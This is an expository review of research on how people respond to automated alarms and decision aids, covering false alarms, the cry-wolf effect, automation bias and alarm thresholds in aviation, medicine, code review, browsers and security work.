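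Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, explain that designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. Where a miss could be catastrophic, a company may choose a wide safety margin, as Anthropic did with the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model.

Wickens and Colcombe also found that a low threshold can improve performance. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course, with an automated alert to help them. In each experiment, the basic version of the alert made 20 errors per 80 aircraft, with 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor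 task. However, more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so 72 per cent of the second alert's alarms were true. The result is therefore weak support for setting a low threshold on a gate whose alarms are true only 17 per cent of the time, or 2 per cent.

### The 70 per cent crossover

The best-known estimate of how reliable an automated aid must be to improve people's performance comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, which drew 35 data points from 20 studies. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the method but gives the number of studies as 16. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of cases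 it got right. The line crossed from harm to help at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they put the crossover at 65 per cent, with a wide interval of 39 to 72. Only two of the 12 studies, both by the same research group, found that an aid made performance worse, and without them the data contain no crossover. A later experiment, Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85 and 96 per cent reliable improved people's ability to detect a signal, which fits the general pattern.

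For a gate against rare events, a bigger difficulty is that reliability includes the times the gate was correctly silent, and the designer can count almost as many of those as she likes. Rein and colleagues examined the Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. At its best settings in a test on Washington traffic, it was 96 per cent reliable if they counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. When they did not count correct silences, it was 19 per cent reliable. About 20 per cent of its alerts were true.

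The same thing happens with Anthropic's full check. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it is right about 99.6 per cent of the time, or 17 per cent if we leave out the cases where it correctly raised no alarm. It therefore passes a 70 per cent test only if those cases are counted.

The people in Wickens and Dixon's studies also had all the raw information that the aid had, and they knew that the aid could be wrong. A person whose agent has just been blocked may have neither advantage. A designer also can't replace the 70 per cent figure with a minimum share of true alarms, because Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between that share and how much an aid helped.

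### Limits for code-checking tools

Software companies have set limits on false alarms from experience. Google runs programs that scan its engineers' code for likely faults, a technique called static analysis. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. A correct warning therefore counts as false if the developer misunderstands and ignores it, while an incorrect warning does not if it leads her to tidy the code.

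Google allows fewer than 10 per cent effective false positives among warnings that appear during code review, when colleagues examine a change before it joins the shared codebase. It allows none for checks that stop the code from compiling. The stricter limit fits the cost rule, since a false alarm that halts someone's work is more disruptive than an unhelpful comment. According to a footnote, the lead author first chose 10 per cent "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seems to satisfy developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

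To enforce the limit, Google puts "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons on each warning, and switches off an analyser when the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10 per cent. Each day in early 2018, the warnings drew more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks from reviewers and about 250 "Not useful" clicks. Counting clicks is looser than applying the definition, because a developer who ignores a warning may click nothing.

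Some effective false positives can be fixed by rewording the warning instead of changing the check. About once a week, a developer complained that one check had miscounted the items passed to a text-formatting function. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the developers were using others. When the team explained this in the warning, the complaints stopped.

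Google's limit is much harder to meet when dangers are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, Anthropic's full check could block only about one harmless action in 11,000 for 90 per cent of its blocks to be correct. It now blocks one harmless action in 250. Faults in code are far more common. Sadowski and colleagues write that a large enough codebase will contain practically any pattern imaginable, so a tool can skip the faults it is unsure of and still find plenty.

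AI code reviewers, which comment on proposed code changes, have mostly missed the 10 per cent mark when researchers judge them by developers' responses. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 comments made by a tool called CodeRabbit from 2023 to 2025. Developers rejected 56.3 per cent of them, though the acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month. About 24 per cent of all the comments studied reported a fault that didn't exist. Many of the other rejected comments were technically sound, but the developer had chosen a quick solution on purpose or preferred another style. The study covers only comments that received a reply, less than a tenth of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit made, so the overall rejection rate could be quite different.

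Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found that developers marked 72.9 per cent of Copilot's AI review comments as resolved, 67.2 per cent of Cursor's and 54.8 per cent of Codex's. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a rate of 73.8 per cent at the manufacturer Beko, and *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate near 40 per cent for Google's AutoCommenter. But whether a comment is marked as resolved is an unreliable sign of whether anyone fixed the problem. In a sample of 470 unresolved comments with replies, Cynthia and colleagues found 114 that developers had accepted.

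Less strict measures give better-looking results. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's AI reviewer as a way to check code that AI systems write faster than people can read it. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI accepted more misses to reduce false alarms and keep developers' trust. It also reports that OpenAI's own developers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the comments. In a talk about the same work, Trębacz (2025) said that over 80 per cent of developers' reactions were positive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark less than 1 per cent of findings as incorrect. Under Google's definition, a finding that an engineer reads and ignores would also count as false.

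Tests with known answers show which alarms are false without anyone having to interpret developers' behaviour, but the share of alarms that are false still depends on the base rate, which here is the proportion of programs that are faulty. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on whether programs were correct. They wrongly rejected 10.6 per cent of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0 per cent when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. They wrongly accepted about 1 per cent of faulty programs either way. If half of the programs are faulty, about 90 per cent of the verdict-only rejections will be right, but if one in ten is faulty, only 51 per cent will be. A team could therefore find the same reviewer dependable on beginners' code but tiresome on experts' code, which is less likely to be faulty.

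## How people respond to false alarms

Researchers call it the cry-wolf effect when people who have had many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. The name comes from Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf attacks. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz also used it for the title of *Cry Wolf* (1984), his book on the psychology of false alarms. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a 1995 study by David Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25 per cent were.

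### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave people alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. Most participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. Only about one in ten answered every alarm when 75 per cent were true or none when 25 per cent were.

Matching leads to more mistakes when people can't tell true alarms from false ones, though it may feel like a sensible compromise. Suppose that 75 per cent of the invoices a payment gate holds are fraudulent, and the accounts clerk knows only that the gate held them. If she rejects them all, she is right 75 per cent of the time. If she matches that rate by rejecting a random 75 per cent, she correctly rejects 0.75 × 0.75 of the invoices and correctly approves 0.25 × 0.25, on average, so she is right 62.5 per cent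 of the time.

Matching can do even more harm when a miss costs more than a false alarm. Suppose 25 of every 100 held invoices are fraudulent, rejecting a good invoice costs 1 unit, and paying a fraudulent one costs 10. Rejecting all 100 costs 75 units. Rejecting 25 at random lets through about 19 frauds and costs about 206 units. Each additional random rejection changes the expected cost by the same amount, so no mixture can cost less than the better of rejecting everything and paying everything.

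This argument doesn't apply if the clerk can look at the invoices, because she can reject the suspicious ones and approve the rest. Many disagreements in the research on false alarms arise because people could check the alarms in some studies but not in others.

### False alarms and misses in the same task

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the harm done by false alarms and misses. They had 32 students use a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge for faults. To spot a fault, students had to check whether a needle had left a permitted range, which changed on every trial. After some practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a fault.

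One group watched the gauge unaided. The others had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a fault, and was either perfect, prone to misses or prone to false alarms. Both faulty aids were wrong on 32 of the 80 trials, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect. The sensitivity figures are for the student and the aid together:

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Sensitivity | Average time to report a fault |
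|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Students whose aid caught every fault but gave false alarms were significantly less accurate, and slower, than students with no aid. The aid that missed 32 faults harmed performance less, and the difference between that group and the unaided one was small enough to be due to chance.

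The false alarms reduced compliance, but the students still used the aid. They agreed with 93 per cent of its true alarms and 35 per cent of its false ones. They could read the gauge, so they treated each alarm as a prompt to check it and then decided for themselves. Because checking took time, they took an average of 1.69 seconds to report the fault after a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid.

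False alarms also reduced reliance, which is harder to justify. This aid never missed a fault, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid raised an alarm. Yet they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, even on trials where the aid correctly stayed silent. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students with the false-alarm-prone aid were checking the gauge unnecessarily.

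Misses had a narrower effect than false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid checked the gauge when the aid was silent, as they should have, and caught nearly all the faults it missed. When it raised an alarm, they agreed every time and responded as fast as students with the perfect aid.

### Why false alarms weaken trust in silence

Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons why false alarms reduced reliance. The aid prone to false alarms interrupted students on 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and 8 for the miss-prone one, so the noise itself may have drawn attention away from the joystick task. Students could also recognize a false alarm as soon as they looked at the gauge, but might not learn of a miss until the end of the trial. They may therefore have decided that the aid was generally bad, without judging its alarms and its silences separately.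 They may also have read the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm quickly, although their slow responses fit poorly with this explanation.

Wiczorek and colleagues designed their experiment to make false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. In the aided parts of the experiment, a red or green signal appeared before every image, and students learned after every answer whether they were right. In two of the groups, green signals were correct 90 per cent of the time. Red signals were correct 95 per cent of the time in one of these groups and 75 per cent in the other. Students with the better red signals treated green as a sign of safety. Students with the worse red signals gave green no measurable weight, even though it was just as accurate.

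In the other two groups, however, changing the accuracy of green signals from 75 to 95 per cent had no significant effect on how students responded to red. False alarms therefore seem to affect reliance even when misses are equally visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them less willing to rely on it when it gives no alarm.

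In the accounts office, a gate that wrongly holds too many invoices might lead the clerk to reread the ones it has passed. That would sometimes be useful, because every real gate misses some fraud. But if the gate rarely passes a fraudulent invoice, she is rereading the invoices where fraud is least likely.

### Evidence that misses can matter more

Other experiments suggest that people react more to missed problems than to false alarms. In *Are false alarms not as bad as supposed after all?* (2010), Nina Gérard and Dietrich Manzey had people run a simulated chemical plant with alarms of widely varying quality. According to Schuler, participants changed their behaviour markedly when the share of silences that were correct fell only a little, but did not react to alarms in the same way. In Schuler's own pooled analysis, people's tendency to check the evidence also seemed more sensitive to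 missed problems than to false alarms, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Alarms that miss faults can also require more of people's attention, even when they help people catch faults. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, gave groups of students in a flight simulation alarms that caught between 69 and 94 per cent of faults. Every group with an alarm did better at catching faults than a group without one. But the group with the least reliable alarm had to put more effort into watching the gauges, and its relative performance on another task declined.

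Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did better with the alert that gave more false alarms and fewer misses. With that alert, 72 per cent of alarms were true, down from 78 per cent with the other, and 82 per cent of silences were correct, up from 71 per cent. The pilots lost a little confidence in the alarms but had better reason to rely on silence. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, only 56 per cent of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were true, compared with all of the perfect aid's. The pilots' result is also less secure than a comparison within one experiment, because it comes from comparing two separate ones.

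In a 2023 mine-detection experiment, published in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the false-alarm rate did not affect people's trust, though they could still have taken longer to respond.

These experiments don't show that false alarms are always worse than misses. Changing the threshold affects the credibility of both alarms and silences, and the size of each change matters. A designer considering a lower threshold should calculate the share of alarms that are true and the share of silences that are correct, both before and after the change. A small loss in the share of true alarms may be worth accepting, but a fall to about half is much more likely to harm performance.

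### Whether people can check, and whether they have time

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants to find out how people respond to alarms they can verify. Participants ordered supplies in a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system inspected containers. The system's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same. The researchers varied only the base rate, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true, depending on the group. Participants earned two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, whether it was a miss or a false alarm.

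In the first experiment, 56 participants could not check whether an alarm was true. In the second half of the session, they answered about 16 per cent of alarms when only 10 per cent were true, and almost all of them when 70 or 90 per cent were true. Many individuals did not match probabilities, although these averages resemble probability matching. Of the 35 people in groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 3 answered at least nine in ten, and 16 answered some and ignored others.

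An average response rate can therefore hide opposite policies. If a company's staff respond to half of its alarms, each person may be responding to half, or half the staff may be responding to every alarm and the rest to none. Schuler adds that a person's average can hide a change over time. Someone who obeys every alarm on Monday and ignores every alarm from Tuesday onwards will appear to have followed a mixed policy all week.

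The second experiment let 80 new participants open a display that showed whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Participants checked nearly every alarm, even in the group where 90 per cent were false. In the two groups with the fewest true alarms, nobody ignored nine in ten alarms.

People with less reliable alarms made better decisions, because those who found the alarms believable often acted without checking. Participants were right about 98 per cent of alarms when only 10 per cent were true, but about 82 per cent when 70 per cent were true. However, checking reduced the number of supply orders they placed correctly. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, participants placed an average of 61 correct orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

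Making the check harder had little effect. In the third experiment, checking an alarm took about 14 seconds, but only 3 of 60 participants ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. Adding other work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, participants also had to exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. In the group where 10 per cent of alarms were true, participants began to ignore alarms again, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90 per cent of them. In the group where 30 per cent were true, checking was still the most common response.

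In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton and colleagues varied the share of alarms that people needed to detect (2, 6 or 10 per cent) and the time between alarms (one to eight seconds). The pace affected detection, but the share did not. The study tested only a narrow range of low shares, so it doesn't show that people would respond in the same way to a system in which 90 per cent of alarms are true.

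Participants in the plant experiments also checked alarms more often when 30 per cent were true than when 70 per cent were. In both cases, participants who acted on the more likely answer without checking would have been wrong 30 per cent of the time. People seemed to find it worse to ignore a true alarm than to obey a false one, even though the experiment penalised both equally. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant scenario may have encouraged this caution.

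Their first experiment also conflicts with the finding that false alarms weaken reliance. In the three groups where at least 86 per cent of silences were correct, people relied on silence whether 10, 30 or 50 per cent of alarms were true. But the researchers did not design the experiment to test for that effect, and people who couldn't inspect the containers had little else to rely on.

The most useful finding for designers is that people will tolerate many false alarms if they can check them and have time to do so. The clerk is more likely to examine a held invoice if the gate displays the old and new bank details side by side than if she has to look them up in another program. She may still stop checking when she is short of time at the end of the month, and a developer who gets an approval prompt in the middle of other work might too.

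### Distrust that spreads to other alarms

Most workplaces have several alarms, and people may not judge each one separately. David Keller and Stephen Rice tested this in *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (2010). Participants in a simulated flight task followed a target while monitoring several gauges, each with its own automated aid. Some aids were perfect and others made mistakes. Participants treated the perfect aids much like the unreliable ones, instead of depending on them more.

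The clerk's payment gate might contain a very accurate check for duplicate invoices and a poor one for unusual amounts. If both produce the same red banner, she has little chance to learn the difference, and the poor check could lead her to distrust the good one. Different names and appearances might help her trust each check appropriately, but participants in the flight task had separate aids on separate gauges and still treated them as one. Fixing or removing the poor check is safer than expecting users to discount only its warnings.

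This also means a company should judge a new alarm by its effect on existing checks as well as by its own figures. An alarm that catches a few extra dangers could still leave the company catching fewer overall if its false alarms make people doubt five older checks.

### Professionals at work

Participants in laboratory studies have usually used an alarm for only an hour or two, and ignoring it has no serious consequences. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 112 working airport screeners, 99 of whom were included in the analysis. The screeners searched realistic X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated detection system drew a red frame around anything that looked like explosives. It found 75 per cent of the bombs, and 48 of its 80 alarms were true.

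The screeners followed correct alarms far more often than wrong ones, and they found between 90 and 93 per cent of the bombs, including many that the system had missed. They reported little trust in the system, with averages of about 3 on a seven-point scale, but they still used its correct alarms. Like the participants who could check the chemical containers, they could see the evidence themselves.

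The experiment compared two kinds of wrong alarm. For one group, all 32 wrong alarms appeared on harmless bags. For another, they all appeared on bags that contained a gun or a knife outside the red frame, which Huegli and colleagues call a miscue. A third group saw equal numbers of each. Screeners who saw miscues missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points. They may have examined the frame, decided that it held no bomb, and stopped searching too soon.

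An alarm can therefore do harm even when the user correctly rejects it. A clerk warned about an invoice's bank details might confirm that they are correct and approve the payment without noticing that the amount is wrong. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to a second search, so that the first screener doesn't have to decide whether the alarm is true. The first screener would still search the image for other weapons.

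All three groups saw the same number of wrong alarms, so the study can't show how screeners would respond to more of them. Also, 24 per cent of the bags in the study contained a weapon or bomb, compared with only about 2 to 4 per cent at real airports, even after security staff add test images. The lower rate at airports leaves more room for a cry-wolf effect.

In air traffic control, the short-term conflict alert warns controllers when two aircraft come too close. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes it as the last line of defence in the air traffic management system. In *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system*, Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 497 real alerts at five US facilities to see whether controllers responded and how quickly.

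In a fuller account published that year in the journal *Human Factors*, the team reported that 45 per cent of alerts were false, ranging from 28 to 58 per cent between facilities. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the team found no evidence that they were ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic on radar, so they didn't depend on the alert to tell them where to look.

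### Hospital drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact or the patient has an allergy. Doctors can usually override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found override rates of 49 to 96 per cent.

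A high override rate looks like a cry-wolf effect, but it may also mean that doctors are correctly rejecting bad advice. Karen Nanji and colleagues separated the two in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). They found that doctors had overridden 53 per cent of about 157,000 alerts, then reviewed a sample of the overrides to judge whether each was appropriate. On average, 53 per cent were. The results for two types of alert were very different:

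| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| All types | 53% | 53% | 25% |

The last column is only an estimate, calculated by multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate. Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but the allergy alerts were mostly a nuisance, whereas doctors should have followed most of the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates might remove both kinds of alert, or try to persuade doctors to obey both.

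Overriding an alert inappropriately can hurt patients. In a 2018 study of intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues judged 82 per cent of doctors' overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential injuries from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides therefore accounted for much of the actual or potential harm, although they were a minority.

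The number of alerts seems to matter as well as their quality. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied reminders to primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. It also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose. The study was observational, so part of the pattern may be due to sicker patients, who tend to trigger more reminders and leave clinicians less time to deal with them.

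### Browser warnings and habituation

Web browsers warn people about sites that may carry malicious software, imitate another site to steal passwords, or lack a valid security certificate to prove their identity. Security experts once widely assumed that users clicked past all such warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt tested this in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), using records of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox.

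Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and password theft, and about a quarter of Chrome's. For certificate warnings, they continued past a third in Firefox and 70 per cent in Chrome. The two browsers may have had different kinds of users, but their warnings also differed. Firefox required more steps to continue, and by default it saved a user's decision to accept a site, so users saw fewer repeated warnings.

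Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning (Felt et al., *Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). The new version used simpler language, made the button for leaving the site prominent, and hid the option to continue behind another link. The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. But the redesign did not achieve its other aim of helping people understand the threat, and it gave them no better way to tell which warnings were true.

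Many certificate warnings were false alarms. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (2017), Mustafa Acer and colleagues examined a sample of more than 300 million certificate errors and found that problems with the user's own computer or network, such as a clock set to the wrong date, caused more than half of them. Google responded with more specific warnings that told people how to fix the problem, for example by correcting the clock. A general warning about attackers in such cases gives users another reason to disbelieve the browser.

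Even true warnings can lose their effect through habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, which depends on people learning that alarms are often false, habituation requires only repetition. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time someone saw the same warning, and fell further with more repetitions. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better.

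A person needs less effort to recognise a familiar warning, so less brain activity doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (2018), Robert Reeder and colleagues asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about warnings they had just seen. People gave many reasons for continuing or turning back, often to do with the particular site. The researchers found no single dominant problem, such as habituation, in the modern warnings. Changing a warning's colours may get it noticed, but it won't help someone who has read the warning and trusts the site for a mistaken reason.

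### Alert overload among security analysts

Security analysts check alerts about possible attacks on a company's computers. They work under several of the conditions that made people ignore alarms in the laboratory: real attacks are rare, alerts arrive constantly, and each one takes time to check. In Splunk's *State of Security 2025*, a survey of security professionals, more than half of respondents said they had too many alerts, and more than half said they had too many false ones. Splunk sells software for managing alerts, and the survey can't show how many real attacks analysts missed.

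*99% False Positives* (2022), by Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic, examined what analysts mean by a false alarm, using a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21. Many of the alerts that analysts dismissed were technically correct. The system had detected the behaviour it was designed to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate cause, such as an administrator testing the network. A better detector of that behaviour would raise the same alerts. Removing them requires giving the system information about the company, such as which administrator is running tests this week.

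Analysts often receive more alerts than they can check. Suppose five analysts receive 500 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and each alert takes one analyst ten minutes to investigate. Checking them all would take 83 hours of work, but the team has only 40. More than half the alerts would go without a proper check, even if the analysts were conscientious and had been told to take every alert seriously.

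The team could instead rank alerts by how likely they are to be true and how much harm they might signal. The evidence for graded alarms is mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite research in which graded alarms considerably improved decisions when people had no other information to consult. But Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level to their cockpit alert. In their first experiment, the extra level helped pilots respond faster when the flying task was easy but slowed them down when it was hard. A security team would need to test a ranking during its busiest shifts, when analysts most need help choosing what to check.

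## When people accept a decision they should question

People can also accept a system's decision when they have good reason to question it. These errors are harder to notice than ignored alarms, because people rarely complain about a decision that seems to have gone smoothly.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues drew this distinction in a definition that appears in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of advice from hiring software.

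Suppose the payment gate marks an invoice as fraudulent because the supplier's bank details have changed. If the clerk rejects the invoice even though she has the supplier's genuine letter about the change, she makes an error of commission. If the gate passes a forged invoice and she pays it without checking it, she makes an error of omission.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that attention plays a central part in such errors. A busy person looks less often at a job that a machine seems to be handling well, and when failures are rare she has little reason to look again. If one in every 1,000 invoices the gate passes is forged, and checking an invoice takes three minutes, the clerk would have to work for 50 hours, on average, to find one forgery. Skipping the check is a mistake only if a forgery costs the firm more than 50 hours of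 her time.

### How often wrong advice leads to a wrong decision

Kate Goddard, a health informatics researcher in London, included a systematic review of automation bias in her doctoral thesis and published a version with colleagues in 2012. She began with 13,821 papers and kept 74 studies, most of them from aviation and healthcare.

Only four studies, all from healthcare, were similar enough to pool. Three tested how people read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, when a computer had misinterpreted it. The fourth compared how well nurses caught errors in computer-generated and handwritten medication orders. People given the faulty computer output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54 per cent), compared with 172 of 407 (42 per cent) for people without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of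 a wrong decision by 26 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 44 per cent).

That increase is relative. In absolute terms, wrong advice added about 12 wrong decisions per 100 to the 42 people would have made anyway. The estimate also excludes cases where the computer was right, so it doesn't measure whether the systems did more harm than good. Four other studies in the review compared people's answers before and after they consulted a system. People dropped a correct answer for a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. In the study with the 6 per cent figure, doctors gained a correct diagnosis in 12 per cent of cases, so their accuracy improved overall.

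Goddard then ran her own experiment with 26 general practitioners (GPs). Each wrote prescriptions for 20 imaginary patients, saw computer advice that was right 70 per cent of the time, and could then change the prescription. Their accuracy rose from 50.4 to 58.3 per cent. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1 per cent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2 per cent.

These figures suggest that the GPs could barely tell good advice from bad. The advice was wrong in about 156 of the 520 cases, and the GPs' first answer was probably right in about half of those. They changed about 27 right answers to wrong ones, so they gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the advice contradicted it. By the same reasoning, they corrected a wrong answer 38 per cent of the time when the advice was right. Their accuracy rose mainly because most of the advice was good.

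Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that 27 radiologists depended much more heavily on advice, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
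|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably helped the radiologists do better than they would have alone. The sequence of ten correct suggestions may also have made them less careful. Even so, the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

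### Where the two reviews disagree about causes

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Like Goddard, they conclude that people accept a system's decisions too readily when they trust it, when the task is hard, and when they are overloaded or short of time. The two reviews agree less on what prevents this.

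Goddard found that people who were confident in their own judgement depended less on automation. Romeo and Conti conclude that confidence without expertise is not enough to prevent over-reliance. They cite an experiment by Raymond Bond and colleagues in which 30 physicians read ECGs, some with wrong automated diagnoses. The wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from 85 to 42 per cent among cardiology fellows, and from 86 to 27 per cent among the other physicians. Confidence predicted accuracy only among the fellows.

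The newer review adds that people's knowledge of AI affects how readily they accept its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 people an aircraft identification task with AI recommendations. People who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount accepted too much of it, and those who knew the most struck the best balance between accepting and rejecting it. Romeo and Conti attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

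Goddard's review emphasizes a person's general tendency to trust automation, while Romeo and Conti emphasize more the person's trust in a particular system at a particular moment. In one experiment they cite, people with a stronger general tendency to trust were less likely to follow advice. In another, that tendency did lead people to accept advice too readily, but indirectly, by raising their trust in the situation at hand.

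Three of the 35 experiments found no automation bias. Participants followed advice that matched their existing beliefs and doubted advice that didn't. In one experiment, people were more inclined to end a teacher's contract because of a low algorithmic score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Reminding such people that algorithms make mistakes would probably do little, since their error doesn't come from the algorithm. Romeo and Conti reply that these studies don't explain why experts who rate AI advice poorly still follow it when it is wrong, as radiologists did in an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues.

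### Too little compliance and too much reliance

Some airport X-ray machines mark possible explosives automatically. European rules let passengers leave laptops in their bags at checkpoints where the machines are advanced enough, which speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) tested how screeners use the machine's alarms when laptops stay in bags.

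The study covered 98 working screeners, who each judged 384 images with at most 15 seconds per image. Sixteen images contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, all inside electronic devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no detector. A second group saw them in trays and had a detector, and a third had the detector but saw the devices inside packed bags.

The detector drew a red frame on 12 of the 16 bomb images and on 34 harmless ones. So only 26 per cent of its alarms were correct, while nearly 99 per cent of the images it left unmarked contained no bomb. The researchers told the screeners the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate beforehand.

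| Screeners' decisions | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a true alarm | 42% | 54% |
| Correctly dismissed a false alarm | 87% | 92% |
| Missed a bomb that the detector had not flagged | 60% | 82% |

The screeners who checked packed bags followed the alarms too rarely and relied too much on the machine when it gave no alarm. Raising their trust in the machine might have reduced the first error but worsened the second. But their answers to a trust questionnaire had no significant relationship with either behaviour.

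Both errors could have the same cause. A screener who can't make out what is in a bag can't confirm a true alarm or spot a bomb that the detector missed. She may instead rely on knowing that most alarms are false and nearly all unmarked bags are safe.

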